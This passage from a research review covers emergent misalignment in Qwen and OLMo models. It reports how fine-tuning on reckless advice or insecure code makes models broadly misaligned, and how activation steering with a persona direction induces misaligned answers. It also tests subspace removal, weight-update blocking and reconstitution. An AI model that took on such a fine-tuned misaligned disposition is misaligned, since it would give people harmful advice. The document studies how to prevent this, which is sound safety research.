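| Removed after fine-tuning (27.9% without removal) | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added to the original model, strongest coherent dose | 45.4% | 0.0% |

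Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it later, although the explanation may instead be that removal is a weaker intervention once training is over.

For the last row, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction at the same three layers. As the added vector grew from 10% to 30% of a typical activation's length, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent. A direction built entirely from descriptions of a speaker can therefore make the Assistant behave like that speaker, much as the vectors from descriptions of Alex did.

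The prevention result held in several further tests. Misalignment stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the Assistant direction. This matters because the subspace overlaps with that direction (cosine similarity 0.565), so removing all of it might have worked by disturbing the Assistant. A second pass through the training data raised misalignment to just 0.02%.

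The random control is less convincing than it looks because a random four-dimensional subspace contains only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, while the reckless-speaker subspace contains much more. Removing a different subspace that also contains a large share might have prevented misalignment too, but Nadaf did not test this.

### What did the intervention prevent?

The model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the behavior in its training data. On financial questions, the share of answers in the reckless style fell from 90.2% to 0.0%, although Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this drop. The same alignment scores determined both this share and the misalignment rate, so anything that made all the answers more responsible would have lowered both.

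Neither measure shows whether the model could still portray a reckless adviser if asked. Nadaf had a suitable 120-item test covering villains' dialogue, explanations of malware and critiques of insecure code, but did not run it on this model. Without that result, we cannot tell whether the intervention prevented a disposition or damaged the model's ability to represent bad speakers.

A third possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice only when the subspace is missing. The subspace was removed during training but restored for the tests, and if so, restoring it would have made the model give careful advice again. Testing the model with the subspace still removed would check this, but Nadaf lists no such test.

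### An attempt to split disposition from depiction

In a separate experiment, Nadaf looked for a direction that carries the disposition but not the ability to depict a villain. The first step was to find a disposition direction u by having the original model read identical text after descriptions of a misaligned and an aligned assistant. To find directions for depiction, Nadaf kept the assistant helpful and varied whether its task was to quote a villain or a neutral character. Subtracting the overlap gives

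w = u − Pu

where Pu is the part of u that lies in the depiction subspace. Almost all of u remained, between 98.6% and 99.4% depending on the layer, so the two looked distinct geometrically.

The next step was to remove w from the matrices that write to the residual stream at three layers, and see which ability suffered more. Nadaf measured each ability with a margin:

margin = ln P(bad text) − ln P(alternative)

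For disposition, the bad text was a misaligned answer to an ordinary question and the alternative was an aligned answer. For depiction, the bad text was a competent portrayal of a bad character or author, and the alternative was a refusal or a reply that went off track. If w carried only the disposition, removing it should have lowered the first margin much more than the second. The disposition margin instead fell by 0.233 and the depiction margin by 0.460:

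selectivity = 0.233 − 0.460 = −0.227

The 95% interval ran from −0.84 to 0.35, so the experiment found no sign of a selective effect but could not rule one out. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 195 disposition items and 120 depiction items were independent, when they came from only 75 and 24 distinct prompts. When Nadaf analyzed the results by prompt, the test could not reliably detect the smallest effect the study had aimed to find.

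A bigger problem is that the model had little tendency to give misaligned answers even before the edit. It was the original Qwen model, which gave none in 400 samples on a standard set of questions. The same test would be more informative on a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned.

One control suggests that depicting a character and being disposed to act like one are at least partly distinct. Removing the leading depiction direction lowered the depiction margin by 0.799 but the disposition margin by only 0.048. The model became worse at writing villains but hardly less inclined to act like one, which is the reverse of what a developer would want.

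### Blocking the weight changes

Nadaf also tried restricting which changes fine-tuning could make to the model's parameters. Blocking changes along the reckless-speaker subspace left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the block. Nadaf then found eight directions shared by the weight changes of three models that other researchers had made misaligned with bad medical, financial and sports advice. These directions were a more promising target, and Nadaf blocked a new fine-tuning run on reckless financial advice from writing along them.

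| Fine-tuning run | Disposition margin | Depiction margin |
|---|---|---|
| No block | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Shared directions blocked | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Random directions blocked | −34.76 | 9.56 |

Blocking the shared directions lowered the odds of a misaligned answer, relative to an aligned one, by a factor of about 1.7 on average, and the odds of an in-character response, relative to the alternative, by a factor of about 330. The share of misaligned answers in ordinary tests fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. By the measure suggested earlier, the model lost about 11 nats of depiction for each nat of disposition, but the two margins come from different kinds of text, so this ratio is rough.

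The comparison leaves out the original model, which weakens the evidence that the two are hard to separate. Fine-tuning on reckless advice may itself have made in-character text more likely, in which case the block may have prevented an increase instead of destroying an existing ability. At 3.50, the model still favored the in-character text on average. Nadaf also planned to test a weaker block, which might have shown whether disposition can fall before depiction does, but tested only the full-strength version.

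Bad fine-tuning could also make a model worse at depicting characters. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that emergent misalignment involves damage to a model's ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep them consistent. They have models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different people, then measure how much the answers vary between characters and within each one. If they are right, a model's own behavior can become more villainous even as its ability to play villains declines. Researchers would then need to measure depiction before and after the bad fine-tuning, or they could blame an intervention for damage that the fine-tuning had caused.

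### Bringing the behavior back

When an edited model behaves well, the edit may have removed the disposition or only suppressed it. Nadaf proposes a reconstitution test, which measures how strong a push it takes to bring the behavior back. The test used the original model with an edit to six matrices that write to the residual stream:

W ← W − QQᵀW

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the reckless-speaker subspaces from the three middle layers. After this edit, the outputs of the six matrices have no component along those directions.

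Nadaf then added the leading direction to the activations in increasing doses, without further training, and measured the smallest dose that raised the disposition margin by at least 4 nats. If the edit had really removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the unedited one. Both models reached the threshold at 15% of a typical activation's length, and the margin rose about 21% faster with dose in the edited model. A random direction had almost no effect. When Nadaf extracted the disposition's subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the region the edit had cleared, probably because other layers still wrote there.

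This edit was unlikely to pass because it stopped six matrices from producing the signal but barely changed the later layers that respond to it, and the experimenter then supplied the signal directly. The result is good evidence against this edit, but it does not rule out other edits to the parameters. For example, Nadaf never tried removing the eight shared directions after training.

Failing the test also doesn't prove that a model has residual support for the character. The recognizer in the earlier toy calculation would fail too, because steering works on it. Testing with a prompt would give better evidence, and Nadaf tried one on the edited model without adding a direction. However, the paper's main text reports that the margin crossed the threshold, while its appendix reports that it rose but did not cross.

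A model could also pass the reconstitution test without having lost anything. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) added a direction from a misaligned fine-tune to the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and got no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. A persona vector built from the ordinary model itself, added at the same strength, produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. Testing only the first direction would have made the ordinary model seem unable to express the behavior. The test therefore needs several directions built in different ways.

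### Learning a harmful skill without the character

Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that a model can learn a harmful skill without becoming broadly malicious. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small low-rank addition to them. Full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code, but only 0.3% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 3.4% with LoRA.

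The misalignment rate also fell as the rank of the LoRA addition rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small addition cannot easily build a new mechanism for insecure code, so training instead amplifies an existing malicious character, which also makes such code more likely. Full fine-tuning, they suggest, has enough capacity to build the specific skill. They do not present full fine-tuning as a general remedy, because it made about 22% of answers misaligned when the training data was bad medical advice.

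Other interventions reduced misalignment without removing the skill. Nadaf reports that in Drake and Eberstadt's tests, removing a persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction, and the model still learned the coding behavior. Inoculation prompting lowered it from 4.75% to 0.0%. This method asks for the unwanted behavior during training, so that the examples are weaker evidence about the speaker's character. However, Nadaf notes that other researchers could still elicit bad behavior from inoculated models, so inoculation may make the character less likely by default while leaving the model able to act as it.

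These results contrast with Nadaf's main experiment, in which the trained behavior disappeared completely. They are the best evidence so far that some separation is possible, but the behavior that survived was writing insecure code. A model can do that without understanding or portraying a malicious person, so these experiments do not show that knowledge of the character survived.

Removing a direction after training had a limited effect here too. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own persona direction from one group of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the persona direction at every layer lowered misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

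Pushing a model away from the character during training can make the model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Both results held in three training runs, and subtracting random directions did not raise misalignment in either model.

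They suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the bad advice requires a projection of 4 along the persona direction, and the model starts at 1. Training would normally add 3. If the experimenter subtracts 5 throughout training, training has to add 8 to reach 4, and the projection rises to 9 when the subtraction stops. Removing the direction avoids this because it sets the projection to zero however much training adds, so adding more has no benefit.

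### Models that read less harmful text

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show where the subspace came from. Drake and Eberstadt found that their persona direction was already readable in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier ranked a misaligned response above an aligned one between 84% and 93% of the time. If pretraining supplies such directions, a model pretrained without the relevant text could show what the internal representations look like when a model has never learned the character.

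Existing models allow only part of this comparison. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filters out some harmful text and rewrites some of it to explain why it is harmful, so that the model doesn't lose useful information. Its models therefore still learn about harmful people and ideas, though from a different point of view. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trains 1.7-billion-parameter models on similar data and probes their final layer to see how well it separates safe from harmful web text. The probe measures what the models know about harmful content but not how likely they are to produce it.

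Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained several copies of the small model OLMo-1B on the same filtered web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then trained probes on each attention head to recognize toxic statements. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on the copy whose data was 25% 4chan text than on the copy with none. Among the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic in the copy trained with 4chan text and 6 in the copy trained without it.

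A model can have a readable toxicity direction even when its developers filtered most toxic text out of its training data. A surviving direction is therefore weaker evidence that the model once learned to imitate a character. However, the copy trained on filtered data still produced some toxic language. Its continuations of one set of test prompts had an average toxicity of 41.4 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for a copy whose data was 10% 4chan text.

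The copy trained on more toxic text was easier to correct. Weak steering away from toxicity lowered its toxicity score from 49.5 to 16.3, but lowered the filtered copy's score only from 41.4 to 36.3. DPO lowered the scores to 27.5 and 38.9, respectively. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in directions that overlap more with other concepts. In their toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, adding examples of a rare feature reduced its overlap with the others. If the same is true of characters, filtering could make a villain's disposition harder to separate from the model's other knowledge.

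These experiments used small models and measured only toxic language. A study by Tice and colleagues, which Nadaf describes, measured broad misalignment in models pretrained on four different data mixes. The mixes led to different initial rates of misalignment, but after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, even the models with the lowest initial rate became broadly misaligned.
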